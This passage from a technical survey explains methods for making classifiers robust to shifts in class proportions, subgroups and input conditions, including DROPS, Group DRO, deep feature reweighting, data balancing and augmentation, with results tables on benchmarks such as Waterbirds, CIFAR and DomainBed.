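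Small classes make those measurements noisy. If a class has 10 held-out examples and a true error of 50%, the measured error has a standard error of 16 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for 1,000 examples. A multiplicative update like AdvShift's depends on the size of each class's measured loss, so noise can send the mix in the wrong direction or make it oscillate. Choi and Seo instead identify the worst-performing class and shift the mix towards it. Identifying the worst class is easier than measuring how much worse it is, though with 10 examples per class, noise will still sometimes lead to the wrong choice.

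Choi and Seo report higher worst-class accuracy than earlier minimax methods and methods for imbalanced data. But their method trains the network on fewer examples of each rare class until the final fine-tuning, which could hurt performance when a class has only a handful of examples.

Other recent work on worst-case training uses different uncertainty sets. *Efficient Large-Scale Learning of Minimax Risk Classifiers* (2025) considers all distributions whose averages on chosen features stay close to those in the training data. It gives an upper bound on the error if the distribution behind the training data belongs to that set, so the bound protects against sampling error more than against a later change in class proportions. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) compares worst-case and standard training when the data change, and finds that worst-case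 training has better error bounds. But its sets use the Wasserstein distance, which depends on how far the examples have to move, so the result does not directly apply to changes in class proportions.

### Adjusting a trained network for the worst mix

Worst-case protection does not have to involve retraining. Wei, Narasimhan and colleagues (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts*, prove that the best probabilities for the worst mix within a radius δ of equal proportions have a familiar form:

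adjusted probability(y) ∝ p_train(y given x) × g(y) / π_train(y)

This is the prior correction again, with g as the target proportions. The only new task is to find g, and their method, DROPS, does so on a labelled validation set. It repeats three calculations:

- It compares the KL divergence between g and equal proportions with δ. If g is too far away, a penalty λ rises, and otherwise λ falls.
- It sets g(y) proportional to e^(loss of class y / λ), so classes with a high validation loss get more weight, and a larger λ keeps the weights closer to equal.
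- It rescales the network's outputs with the new g and measures the class losses again.

In theory, the final classifier averages the rescaled outputs from all the rounds. The same trained network can be used for several radii, each with its own constants. Wei and colleagues prove that the classifier's worst-case loss approaches the best possible, up to two error terms. One shrinks as the validation set grows. The other depends on how far the network's probabilities are from the true ones, so poor calibration weakens the guarantee here too.

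They tested DROPS on cut-down versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, again with an imbalance of 100:1. The middle column for each dataset gives accuracy at the worst class mix within a radius of 1, which includes mixes with only four of CIFAR-10's ten classes or 37 of CIFAR-100's hundred.

| Method | CIFAR-10, equal mix | CIFAR-10, worst mix in radius | CIFAR-10, worst class | CIFAR-100, equal mix | CIFAR-100, worst mix in radius | CIFAR-100, worst class |
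|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 69.3% | 43.3% | 36.0% | 38.0% | 6.5% | 0.0% |
| AdvShift | 69.4% | 48.2% | 44.7% | 38.4% | 10.7% | 2.1% |
| Logit adjustment after training | 77.9% | 64.5% | 63.2% | 43.7% | 14.3% | 3.4% |
| DROPS | 80.2% | 75.5% | 71.6% | 43.2% | 25.6% | 8.6% |

DROPS improved the worst-case results substantially, while lowering average accuracy by half a point on CIFAR-100 and not at all on CIFAR-10. AdvShift barely improved on standard training at equal class proportions, probably because it was designed to protect performance at proportions near those in the training data, and equal proportions are far from a 100:1 imbalance.

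The comparison gives DROPS an important advantage, because DROPS fitted its constants to the validation set while the other methods used that set only to choose settings. The validation set is balanced and consists of a tenth of the original training images, or about 500 per class on CIFAR-10, whereas the rarest class has only about 50 images in the training set. A builder who had 500 extra images of a rare class would probably do better to train on most of them. The balanced softmax baseline also looks wrong, since it scored 78.8% on CIFAR-10 at an imbalance of 50:1 but only 35.6% at 100:1, far below standard training. Small differences between the methods therefore deserve little trust.

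The CIFAR-100 results also show that a guarantee covering every possible class mix can be weak. Even with DROPS, accuracy on the worst class was 8.6%, so the builder could promise no more than that for an arbitrary mix. For mixes within a radius of 1, worst-case accuracy was 25.6%.

Adjusting the outputs is the obvious place to start for a builder with a calibrated network and a reasonably large validation set, since it needs no retraining and is easy to redo when the forecast changes. *Softmin Discrete Minimax Classifier for Imbalanced Classes and Prior Probability Shifts* describes another method for existing image networks, which divides the feature space into regions and computes a randomised rule that nearly equalises the class errors. Because the rule is randomised, two people with identical scans could get different answers, which may make the method unusable in a clinic.

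## When the proportions of subgroups within classes change

The corrections so far assume that the examples within each class stay the same. But a class often contains several kinds of example, and their shares can change even when the class proportions don't. To study this problem, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built Waterbirds, an image dataset for training networks to tell waterbirds from landbirds. They placed photographs of birds on backgrounds of land or water. In the training images, waterbirds usually appear on water and landbirds on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 images show a waterbird on land.

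A subgroup is the set of examples that share both a class and another attribute, so two kinds of bird and two backgrounds make four subgroups. After standard training, one network had an average test accuracy of 97.3%, but its worst-group accuracy, which is its accuracy on the subgroup where it did worst, was 60.0%.

As in the earlier example of early and advanced melanomas, a change in the mix within a class changes the network's recall on that class. If more waterbirds appear on land, recall on waterbirds falls even when waterbirds are exactly as common as before. Adjusting the logits for class proportions can't correct this, because what has changed is the first factor in

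p(x given y) = sum over attributes a of p(a given y) × p(x given y, a)

Using the background is sensible on the training data. Suppose the two kinds of bird are equally common, and 95% of waterbirds but only 5% of landbirds appear on water. By Bayes' rule, a water background multiplies the odds of a waterbird by 0.95/0.05 = 19. A blurry bird that could equally well be either kind therefore has a 0.95 probability of being a waterbird if it is on water and 0.05 if it is on land. If the new photographs show both kinds equally often on each background, the correct probability is 0.5 on either background, and the network's confident answers about such birds are right only half the time.

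A builder who knows the new subgroup proportions can train the network to recognise all four subgroups, adjust the logits for those proportions, and add up the subgroup probabilities for each kind of bird. Usually, though, the builder knows only that the link between bird and background may not hold.

### Four types of subgroup shift

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, divide an input into core features, such as the bird itself, and attributes, such as the background. Bayes' rule then gives

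p(y given x) = [p(core given y) / p(core)] × [p(a given y, core) / p(a given core)] × p(y)

They treat the first factor as stable. The second contains the influence of the attribute and the third that of the class proportions. They distinguish four basic types of shift:

- **Spurious correlation.** An attribute goes with a class in training but not in use, like the backgrounds in Waterbirds.
- **Attribute imbalance.** Some attribute values are much rarer than others in training but not in use. For example, only 5% of the mole photographs might come from camera B, in both classes.
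- **Class imbalance.** Some classes are much rarer than others in training but not in use.
- **Unseen attributes.** Some attribute values never occur in training, such as images from a camera the hospital has yet to buy.

Real collections often combine several types. By Yang and colleagues' count, Waterbirds has the first three. To measure a spurious correlation, they use the normalised mutual information between attribute A and class Y:

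2 × I(A; Y) / [H(A) + H(Y)]

Here H is entropy, a measure of how evenly spread a variable is, and I measures how much knowing the attribute reduces uncertainty about the class. The score is 0 if the attribute gives no information about the class and 1 if the attribute determines the class. In the example with 95% and 5%, it is 0.71. A builder can compute the score for every attribute in the training records to find links with the class that might change.

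### Training for the worst subgroup

Group DRO, the method of Sagawa and colleagues, is worst-case training with subgroups in place of classes. It aims for

minimum over θ of [ maximum over subgroups g of L_g(θ) ]

where L_g is the expected loss on subgroup g. As with classes, this protects against every possible mix. The builder needs to know the subgroup of each training example, but not of new images.

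The algorithm resembles AdvShift without a radius. It keeps a weight q_g for each subgroup and repeats three steps:

1. Choose a subgroup at random, each with equal probability, and draw an example from it.
2. Multiply that subgroup's q_g by e^(η × loss), where η sets the speed, and rescale the weights to add up to 1.
3. Update the network on the example's loss multiplied by q_g.

Over many steps, the subgroups with high losses come to dominate the updates. Training took less than 5% longer than usual.

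Sagawa and colleagues also tested the method on CelebA, a set of celebrity face images, and MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs. In CelebA, the network predicts whether hair is blond or dark, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. In MultiNLI, the network predicts whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and words such as "never" are much more common in contradictions. The table gives worst-group accuracy on the test data.

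| Training | Waterbirds, standard | Waterbirds, Group DRO | CelebA, standard | CelebA, Group DRO | MultiNLI, standard | MultiNLI, Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To convergence, usual settings | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| Strong L2 penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% | not given | not given |
| Stopped early | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

With the usual settings, Group DRO helped on Waterbirds but hardly at all on the other two datasets. Like AdvShift, it relies on training loss, and little remains once a network fits almost every training example. The networks failed because they generalised poorly to new members of the small subgroups.

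Strong regularisation, meaning a large L2 penalty or early stopping, prevents the network from fitting every training example. When the network cannot fit them all, standard training loses accuracy on the rare subgroups, which contribute little to the average loss, so regularisation alone made standard training much worse on both image collections. Group DRO keeps training accuracy high on the worst subgroup, and with regularisation more of that accuracy carries over to new images. On Waterbirds, the L2 penalty had to be 10,000 times its usual strength. On MultiNLI, early stopping helped but a stronger L2 penalty did not.

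Even with regularisation, models generalise less well on small subgroups. On Waterbirds, accuracy on the smallest subgroup was 15.4 points lower in testing than in training, compared with 1.0 point for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n_g to each subgroup's loss, where n_g is its number of training examples and C is a setting to tune. With C = 2, their best value, this adds 0.27 to the loss for the smallest subgroup, the 56 waterbirds on land, and 0.03 for the largest, with 3,498 images. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose by only 1.1 points.

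### Balancing the subgroups instead

A simpler method is to make the subgroups equally common in training. Doing this by dropping images from Waterbirds would leave only 4 × 56 = 224. Sampling each subgroup equally often keeps all the images, but uses each image of a waterbird on land about 62 times as often as each image in the largest subgroup.

Sagawa and colleagues tuned the regularisation of both equal sampling and Group DRO, and found that Group DRO had higher worst-group accuracy on all three datasets: 91.4% against 88.0% on Waterbirds, 88.9% against 83.3% on CelebA, and 77.7% against 64.8% on MultiNLI. Some subgroups are harder than others, so sampling them equally need not make their errors equal. If the loss is convex (bowl-shaped) in the network's parameters, some choice of fixed subgroup weights can match Group DRO. But neural networks rarely have convex losses, and Sagawa and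 colleagues construct a non-convex example in which no fixed subgroup weights can match it.

Later comparisons show a smaller gap. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) found that balancing classes or subgroups, by dropping or reweighting examples, matched the best methods of the time. Training was also faster, and there were no extra settings to tune.

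*Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports results for networks trained with known subgroups, with many of the figures taken from Yang and colleagues. Resampling came within 2 points of Group DRO on all four image collections. On Waterbirds, resampling scored 77.7% and Group DRO scored 78.6%, but Sagawa and colleagues had reported 91.4% for Group DRO. Tuning therefore seems to matter at least as much as the choice between these two methods.

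Park and colleagues' method adds a penalty to worst-group training. The penalty uses the average feature vector of each subgroup to discourage the last layer from relying on differences between backgrounds within a class, and to encourage it to rely on differences between classes on the same background. The method scored 91.2% on Waterbirds, which is higher than the Group DRO score in their table but not higher than the one in the original Group DRO paper.

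### Retraining the last layer on balanced subgroups

A network trained in the standard way may learn to recognise the bird well but still give the background too much weight. To correct this, Kirichenko (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, proposed deep feature reweighting (DFR), which retrains only the last layer. DFR resembles the class-balanced retraining described earlier, but balances subgroups instead of classes.

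After standard training, the second stage needs a small set of examples in which the spurious correlation does not hold, such as equal numbers from all four Waterbirds subgroups. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) describes passing these examples through the frozen layers and fitting a logistic regression to the resulting features. This takes so little computation that Kirichenko reduced the reliance of large ImageNet networks on background and texture in minutes on one graphics processor.

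DFR can only use features that reach the last layer. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) point out that networks sometimes discard key attributes before that layer. They retrain a classifier on selected features from all the layers and report significant gains in worst-group accuracy on several standard benchmarks.

### Twenty algorithms on twelve data sets

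Yang and colleagues compared 20 algorithms on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records, training over 10,000 models. In their main comparison, the attributes were unknown in both the training and validation data. Methods designed for subgroups therefore used classes instead. Group DRO, for example, minimised the loss on the worst class.

Mean worst-group accuracy was 59.9% for standard training. Two methods designed for subgroups, Group DRO and DFR, reached 64.5% and 66.2%. In this setting they had almost no advantage over methods designed for class imbalance, as balanced softmax reached 64.4% and class-balanced retraining of the last layer reached 66.1%.

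Results also varied widely between collections. DFR gained 34 points on CheXpert (chest X-rays), 20 on Waterbirds, 16 on CelebA and 11 on a second set of X-rays. On the other eight collections, it averaged about half a point worse than standard training.

To find out why, Yang and colleagues balanced the training of the feature extractor and the last layer separately. The table shows the percentage-point change in worst-group accuracy from standard training, grouped by the main type of shift in each dataset.

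| Part of the network trained on balanced data | Spurious correlation | Attribute imbalance | Class imbalance | Unseen attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature extractor | −0.3 | +1.1 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| Last layer | +8.1 | 0.0 | +11.9 | −0.4 |

Under spurious correlation and class imbalance, the features seem good enough and the last layer needs correcting. Under attribute imbalance, the network may not have learned good features for the rare attribute, and retraining the last layer can't add them. Balancing the feature extractor helped in that case, but only by 1.1 points.

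No form of balancing helped with unseen attributes, since there are no examples to give more weight. More varied data is more promising. Yang and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy on image tasks rose consistently when networks were first trained on larger and more diverse datasets.

Across the trained models, those with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower precision on the class where precision was worst. A network that labels more X-rays as diseased will find more of the sick patients in a neglected subgroup, but it may raise more false alarms. If false alarms matter, a builder should therefore set a minimum for precision too.

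### Whether equal subgroups are best

The usual target is to make all subgroups equally common, but this can be expensive and may be unnecessary. In *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined other mixes in a simple mathematical model. One feature depends on the class and another on an attribute such as the background. Each feature follows a normal distribution around one of two means, which in their main example lie 1.41 standard deviations on either side of their midpoint.

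When the training subgroups are equal in size, the best rule ignores the background and is Φ(1.41) = 92.1% accurate. Pan and colleagues calculated the best linear classifier for each of 49³ = 117,649 training mixes and its accuracy on equal subgroups. A tenth of these classifiers were at least 91.8% accurate, within 0.3 points of the one trained on the balanced mix.

An uneven mix of subgroups can do well if the attribute is unrelated to the class. If 80% of waterbirds and 80% of landbirds appear on land, for example, the background does not help predict which kind of bird is shown. With equally common classes and unlimited data, the best classifier is then the same as for equal subgroups. Removing the link between attribute and class therefore matters more than making every subgroup the same size.

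In this model, no mix can beat the balanced one, because the balanced training data match the test data exactly. Pan and colleagues then trained real networks on 343 mixes for each of four datasets, three of images and one of text. Many uneven mixes matched the balanced one, and some did better. Hard subgroups may benefit from extra examples, but with so many runs, some mixes would probably do better by chance.

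Their model can also guide data collection by estimating how accuracy would change with each subgroup's share, so the builder can add the examples that should help most. The builder first has to estimate how easily the network distinguishes the classes and the attributes. In tests that started from three uneven mixes, choosing examples this way improved accuracy faster than moving straight towards equal subgroups. But Pan and colleagues chose those mixes because their theory predicted a large difference, so the gain will often be smaller.

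They also used the method to calculate a target mix of subgroups for resampling an artificial version of Waterbirds with 9,000 training images. Worst-group accuracy was 37.6% without resampling, 36.6% after repeating examples to make the subgroups equal and 54.1% after repeating them to reach the calculated mix. The results for dropping examples are harder to interpret because, with equal subgroups, the reported average over subgroups (77.7%) is lower than the reported worst-group accuracy (83.7%), which is impossible.

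An uneven mix of subgroups also worked in the second stage of DFR, giving about the same worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA as equal subgroups. Someone with few images of waterbirds on land may therefore not need exactly as many of them as of the other subgroups. The method has mainly been worked out for two classes and one attribute with two values. It optimises average accuracy over the subgroups, which may not always improve accuracy on the worst one.

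### When balancing fails

Even perfect balance can leave a network dependent on the attribute. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, studied a form of balancing that removes the statistical link between class y and attribute a by weighting each example by

p(y) × p(a) / p(y, a)

If waterbirds and landbirds are equally common, and 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 5% on land as before, a waterbird on land gets a weight of 10 and a waterbird on water gets a weight of about 0.53. The class proportions stay the same.

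Schrouff and colleagues tested this in four artificial situations. In three, the network sorts handwritten digits into low and high, and each image has a strip of coloured noise at the top. In the fourth, it sorts Amazon reviews by whether readers found them helpful, and the attribute is altered spellings of common words. The table gives the results after balancing.

| Situation | Accuracy on the balanced training distribution | Accuracy when the links are absent | Worst-group accuracy when the links are absent |
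|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, colour linked to class | 87.1% | 88.0% | 83.6% |
| Reviews, spelling linked to helpfulness | 57.4% | 58.3% | 39.9% |
| Digits, with a second linked attribute | 76.9% | 64.7% | 55.5% |
| Digits, colour set by class and attribute together | 90.3% | 67.2% | 0.0% |

Balancing worked well in the first situation, where worst-group accuracy had been 38.0% without it. In the third situation, the images also contained a green cross whose position was linked to the class. The researchers balanced only the colour, so the network could still use the cross. Someone who balances melanoma across cameras could have the same problem if doctors at one hospital also tend to place a ruler beside suspicious moles.

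In the last situation, the noise had the first colour only if the digit belonged to the first class and a hidden attribute was absent. No image of the second class had that colour, and reweighting the subgroups can't create one that does. The network could therefore learn that the first colour always meant the first class, which probably explains why it got every example in one subgroup wrong once colour no longer depended on the digit.

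The reviews differ in causal direction, because the text of a review influences whether readers find it helpful, which makes the label an effect of the input. Weights that depend on the label can then distort a relation between text and label that would otherwise have stayed the same. Balancing made accuracy steadier and raised worst-group accuracy from 9.2% to 39.9%. But Schrouff and colleagues argue that it gives up accuracy unnecessarily. They compare its 57.4% accuracy with the 65.8% of a network trained on balanced classes only, although some of that 65.8% came from the spelling shortcut and disappeared once spelling was no longer linked to the label.

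The right choice depends on the causal diagram. For the reviews, they recommend a penalty that makes the network's output independent of the attribute, without balancing first. For the last situation, the output should be independent of the attribute within each class. They also show that balancing can interfere with such penalties, so using both as a precaution may do harm.

### Changes inside a subgroup

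Balancing and Group DRO both assume that the examples within each subgroup stay the same, which is hard to guarantee for a subgroup with only 56 training images. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) tested this assumption by changing the smallest subgroup of CelebA, blond men, so that none wore glasses in the training images and all wore them in the test images. Worst-group accuracy fell from 89.3% to 59.8% for Group DRO and from 80.7% to 50.3% for a version of DFR.

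Their remedy extends Group DRO's uncertainty set. Before each update, the algorithm moves an example's features a short distance in the direction that most increases its loss. It then updates the subgroup weights and the network as Group DRO does, using the altered features. The largest allowed distance is ε/√n_g, where ε is tuned and n_g is the number of examples in the subgroup, so features in a subgroup of 56 can move about eight times as far as those in a subgroup of 3,498.

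This method scored 90.4% on the original version of CelebA and 72.1% on the changed one. That 18-point drop is much smaller than Group DRO's, but it is still large for a change as ordinary as a pair of glasses.

On Waterbirds, the researchers trained with only waterfowl in the smallest subgroup and tested with only seabirds in it. Group DRO scored 91.7%, slightly more than its 90.6% on the original data. The score was higher because the original labels wrongly class three landbird species as waterbirds. With those labels corrected, Group DRO scored 94.1% on the otherwise unchanged data, so the switch to seabirds reduced accuracy.

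### Foundation models for tables

Kim, Jo and Chae (2026) apply Group DRO to tabular foundation models in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*. These models learn from many tables in advance, then predict a new row by comparing it with labelled rows from the user's data. One such model, TabPFN-3, was tested on five standard data sets. Its average accuracy across subgroups was 73.8%, but its worst-group accuracy was 47.9%.

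TabPFN-3 gives each labelled row an attention weight, and the probability of a class is the total weight on rows of that class. In a simulation with two subgroups of 45% each and two of 5% each, when the model classified rows from the small subgroups, it put a median of only 23% of the weight on rows from the same subgroup. After Kim and colleagues adjusted the 8,320 parameters (0.016% of the total) that scale the comparisons behind these weights, the median was 56%.

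The method groups the rows of each class by the similarity of their internal representations, then runs Group DRO on the resulting clusters, so it does not need subgroup labels. On the five data sets, this raised worst-group accuracy to 72.6% and average accuracy across subgroups to 79.3%. Ordinary fine-tuning of nearly the whole model left worst-group accuracy at 48.0% and took nine times as long. An older method that also combines clustering with Group DRO, but without a foundation model, reached 62.9%.

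Part of the gain may come from correcting class imbalance, because the clusters lie within classes and Group DRO ignores how common each cluster is. The method helped less on census data about income, where worst-group accuracy rose from 66.8% to 71.1% on average when training and test data came from the same state. In Massachusetts it fell from 77.0% to 70.9%. A builder without subgroup labels would struggle to notice such a loss, so at least a test set is worth labelling even when the training method doesn't require labels.

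## Training on varied inputs

Balancing can't help with a condition missing from the training data, but a builder who foresees the condition can add examples of it by distorting existing images, collecting data from more places or generating scenes on a computer.

### Why variety works for inputs

As with class proportions, varying the shares of different cameras from batch to batch only tunes a network to their average. But simply having both cameras in the training data can help a great deal, because a photograph often shows which camera took it. If c is the condition, here the camera, the correct probability for an image x is

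p(y given x) = sum over conditions c of p(c given x) × p(y given x, c)

The proportion of images from each camera affects only p(c given x), the probability that image x came from camera c. If the camera can be identified from the image, this probability is 1 for that camera and 0 for the others, whatever the proportions, so one network can give the best answer for every camera. By contrast, a single scan does not show whether it came from a clinic where 2% of patients are ill or one where 50% are.

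Suppose camera A records healthy skin at a brightness of 150, benign moles at 100 and melanomas at 80, and camera B records everything 20 units darker. A network trained only on camera A can separate the moles perfectly with a cut-off at 90, but it will classify every mole from camera B as a melanoma. When the network trains on photographs from both cameras, no cut-off on mole brightness alone works, because a brightness of 80 is a melanoma on camera A and a benign mole on camera B. The network can still separate the moles by how much darker they are than the surrounding skin, which is 70 units for melanomas and 50 for benign moles on both cameras.

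If tight cropping removes all visible skin from the photographs, the network can't tell which camera took them. Its best prediction for a brightness of 80 then depends on how common each camera is, just as it depends on class proportions. Training on varied inputs also can't restore detail lost to noise, and a small network may lack the capacity to perform well under every condition.

### What each method varies and assumes

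**Augmentation** applies a random transformation to each training image and keeps the label. This assumes that the transformation never changes the correct label. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) uses a typical set of transformations for photographs: random crops, mirror images, small changes of colour and, for one image in ten, conversion to grey. The paper describes augmentation as feature removal, because the more a property is varied, the less the network relies on it.

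When the change is known, the builder can often reproduce it exactly in the training data. If a factory's old camera has random noise with a standard deviation of 3 brightness units and the new one has 5, the builder can add noise with a standard deviation of 4 to the old images, because the variances of independent noise add (3² + 4² = 5²). Varying the standard deviation of the added noise from 0 to 4 would cover both cameras.

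**Pooling data from many sites** exposes the network to the differences between them, including ones the builder hasn't thought of, such as how each laboratory stains its slides. This approach assumes that the relation between image and label is the same at every site, and that a new site will differ from the others in similar ways.

Pooling data from several hospitals can also create a spurious correlation between hospital and class. Suppose 40% of the moles from one hospital are melanomas, compared with 10% from another, and the photographs reveal which hospital they came from. The network will then put the odds of melanoma (0.40/0.60) / (0.10/0.90) = 6 times higher for a mole from the first hospital than for an otherwise identical mole from the second. It may also raise the odds at a third hospital whose camera resembles the first one's. Giving every hospital the same class proportions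 in training prevents this.

**Domain randomisation** applies the same idea to simulated data. To train a robot to recognise machine parts, for example, a developer can write a program that draws the parts and randomises the lighting, surface textures, camera angle and background in each image. The program places the parts itself, so it can label each image automatically. The images don't need to look realistic, as long as real images fall within the range of the simulated ones. The method assumes that the randomised properties are unrelated to the label and that whatever the program keeps fixed is accurate. Random lighting won't prepare the network for worn parts, for instance, if every simulated part has perfect edges.

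### When the assumed invariance is wrong

Randomising a property that helps to identify the class destroys information. Colour, for example, varies between cameras but can also be a sign of disease, so randomising it is risky.

The loss of accuracy is easy to calculate for a simple case with two equally common classes, melanoma and benign. A network receives one number for colour and one for shape. Each has a mean of 1 for melanomas and −1 for benign moles, with independent normal variation and a standard deviation of 1. During training, the builder adds a random normal shift with standard deviation s to the colour. The best rule then gives colour 1/(1 + s²) times as much weight as shape. The last column is for a new camera that raises every colour reading by 3.

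| Random colour shift in training | Accuracy, old camera | Accuracy, new camera |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.1% | 62.0% |
| Standard deviation of 1 | 91.0% | 74.8% |
| Standard deviation of 3 | 86.3% | 85.3% |
| Unlimited, so the network ignores colour | 84.1% | 84.1% |

A shift about as large as the expected change protects the network well here, but it raises the error on the old camera by about 6 points. Unlimited shifts are worse on both cameras and double the error on the old one, from 7.9% to 15.9%. No amount of extra training data would reduce that error, because the network has learned to ignore half the evidence.

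The network could avoid most of this loss if its input also included the surrounding skin. When the builder shifts the colour of the whole photograph, the contrast between mole and skin remains, and the network can use that instead. Shifting only the mole's colour would destroy the contrast too.

Geometric changes carry similar risks. Mirroring a photograph of a mole is harmless, but mirroring a chest X-ray makes a heart on the wrong side look normal. A 6 turned upside down is a 9, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz question whether any features identify a digit at every angle. Before choosing a transformation, a builder can ask somebody who knows the task whether they would still give the altered images the same labels.

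### Transfer from one distortion to another

No one can train a network on every possible distortion, so it matters whether training on one kind helps with others. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) ran an early test of this in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, with discouraging results. They trained versions of ResNet-50 from scratch to sort photographs into 16 everyday categories, such as dog, car and chair. They trained some networks on only one type of distortion, some on uniform noise plus one other type, and two on every type but one.

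Each network trained on a single distortion beat human observers on that distortion, often by a large margin. On other distortions, it was sometimes slightly better than a network trained on ordinary photographs and sometimes worse. The most striking failure involved uniform noise, which changes each pixel by a random amount, and salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white. Networks trained on one performed close to chance on the other, although the two look much alike to people.

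Adding more types of distortion did not solve this. The two networks trained on all types but one reached high accuracy on all eight distortions in their training data, which supports the argument that one network can handle many conditions. But on the noise left out of training, their accuracy was only 11% to 14%, where chance is 6.25% and a network trained on that noise exceeds 70%. Networks trained on two distortions improved on some others, but they had trained for twice as long, which may explain the gain.

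The same paper shows that noise can look like a change in class proportions. As uniform noise grew stronger, ResNet-152, a standard network, came to label almost every image a bottle, although all the categories were equally common. Correcting for class proportions would not help, because the network's recall had collapsed.

In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) examined when training on one distortion carries over to others. They trained a network on small CIFAR-10 images with each of the 2⁹ = 512 possible combinations of nine ordinary transformations, five geometric and four of colour. They then tested the networks on 15 corruptions, including noise, blur and artificial weather.

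To measure how similar an augmentation is to a corruption, they used the last hidden layer of a separate network. The position of a transformation t is the average change it causes in that layer's features:

f(t) = average over images of [features of t(x) − features of x]

Researchers drew 100,000 random transformations from each augmentation scheme and measured how far the nearest one was from each corruption's average position. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, a smaller distance went with a lower error, with a rank correlation above 0.6. For example, overlaying shifted copies of an image produces something like motion blur, and networks trained on such images did much better on motion blur even though they had never seen it. The measure failed for some corruptions, such as brightness changes.

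The distance uses the nearest transformation rather than the average because a few similar examples can be enough. When Mintun and colleagues trained a network on a mixture of motion blur and impulse (salt-and-pepper) noise, its error on the noise stayed low until the share of noisy images was almost zero. Adding many dissimilar transformations also did little harm. A developer can therefore cover a broad range of conditions without giving each one a large share of the training data.

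They then built a second benchmark from ten corruptions chosen to differ from those in ImageNet-C, the usual benchmark, but to be equally hard for a network trained with default augmentation. The table gives error rates for ResNet-50. Patch Gaussian adds noise to square patches of an image, AugMix overlays several simple transformations, AutoAugment uses combinations of transformations found by automatic search, and DeepAugment alters an image's representation inside another network.

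| Augmentation | Error, usual corruptions | Error, dissimilar corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Default only | 58.1% | 57.7% |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix together | 41.0% | 48.3% |

Patch Gaussian and AugMix give nearly equal gains on the usual corruptions, at 8.8 and 8.9 points. On corruptions unlike these, the gain falls to 1.1 points for Patch Gaussian but only to 5.3 for AugMix. AugMix probably does better because it is the broader method and so is more likely to produce something close to a new corruption.

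Both studies test networks on unexpected corruptions, and researchers usually keep the test corruptions out of the training data to make such tests fair. A builder who expects a particular kind of noise has no reason to exclude it. The networks that Geirhos and colleagues trained on the same noise they tested did well. Because they transferred poorly to other noise, the training noise should closely match the real distortion. Two kinds of noise that look alike to a person may be quite different to a network. Augmentation was still a dominant approach to such corruptions in 2026, according to *Suppress and Diversify* (2026).

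### Standard training compared with special methods

A developer with data from several sources can pool the data and use standard training, or use one of the many algorithms designed to extract what the sources have in common. In 2020, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared the two approaches using DomainBed, a testbed containing seven image collections, each divided into domains such as photographs, cartoons and sketches. They hid one domain at a time, trained on the rest and tested on the hidden one. They repeated this with randomly chosen settings, training 45,900 networks in total.

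Standard training averaged 67.0% accuracy on the hidden domains. The best of the eight other methods was CORAL, which penalises differences between domains in the means and covariances of the network's features. It reached 67.2%. Group DRO, with domains in place of subgroups, scored 65.5%. Invariant risk minimisation, which tries to learn features for which the same last layer is optimal in every domain, scored 66.0%.

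Standard training doesn't fully solve the problem, however, as its accuracy was only 47.2% on wildlife pictures from cameras in new locations. The comparison also used a larger network and strong augmentation, which earlier studies had often not given standard training. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that both contributed to its good results, and they acknowledge that rival methods might also improve with similar care. It therefore makes sense to try pooling data, augmentation and a good network before anything more complicated.

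A test with rotated digits shows the value of covering the extremes in training. The digits were turned by 0, 15, 30, 45, 60 or 75 degrees, and the network was tested on an angle left out of training. Standard training was about 99% accurate when that angle lay between two training angles, but accuracy fell to 95.6% for 0 degrees and 96.7% for 75, which lay outside the training range. So if a builder expects lighting to vary within some range, it makes sense to include the brightest and darkest conditions in training rather than rely on the network to extrapolate.

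Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also question the premise of some of these tests. They note that anyone who needed to classify cartoons would find it easiest to collect and label a small set of them. That advice suits anticipated changes well, because the builder knows what data to collect.

### Data diversity in CLIP

CLIP, a network OpenAI released in 2021, seemed more robust to changes in data than earlier networks. The original version learned by matching 400 million images from the web with their captions. Most earlier networks lost about 12 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, a newly collected version of the ImageNet test, but CLIP lost only 6. Nobody knew whether the smaller drop was due to the captions, the amount of data, the training loss or the images themselves.

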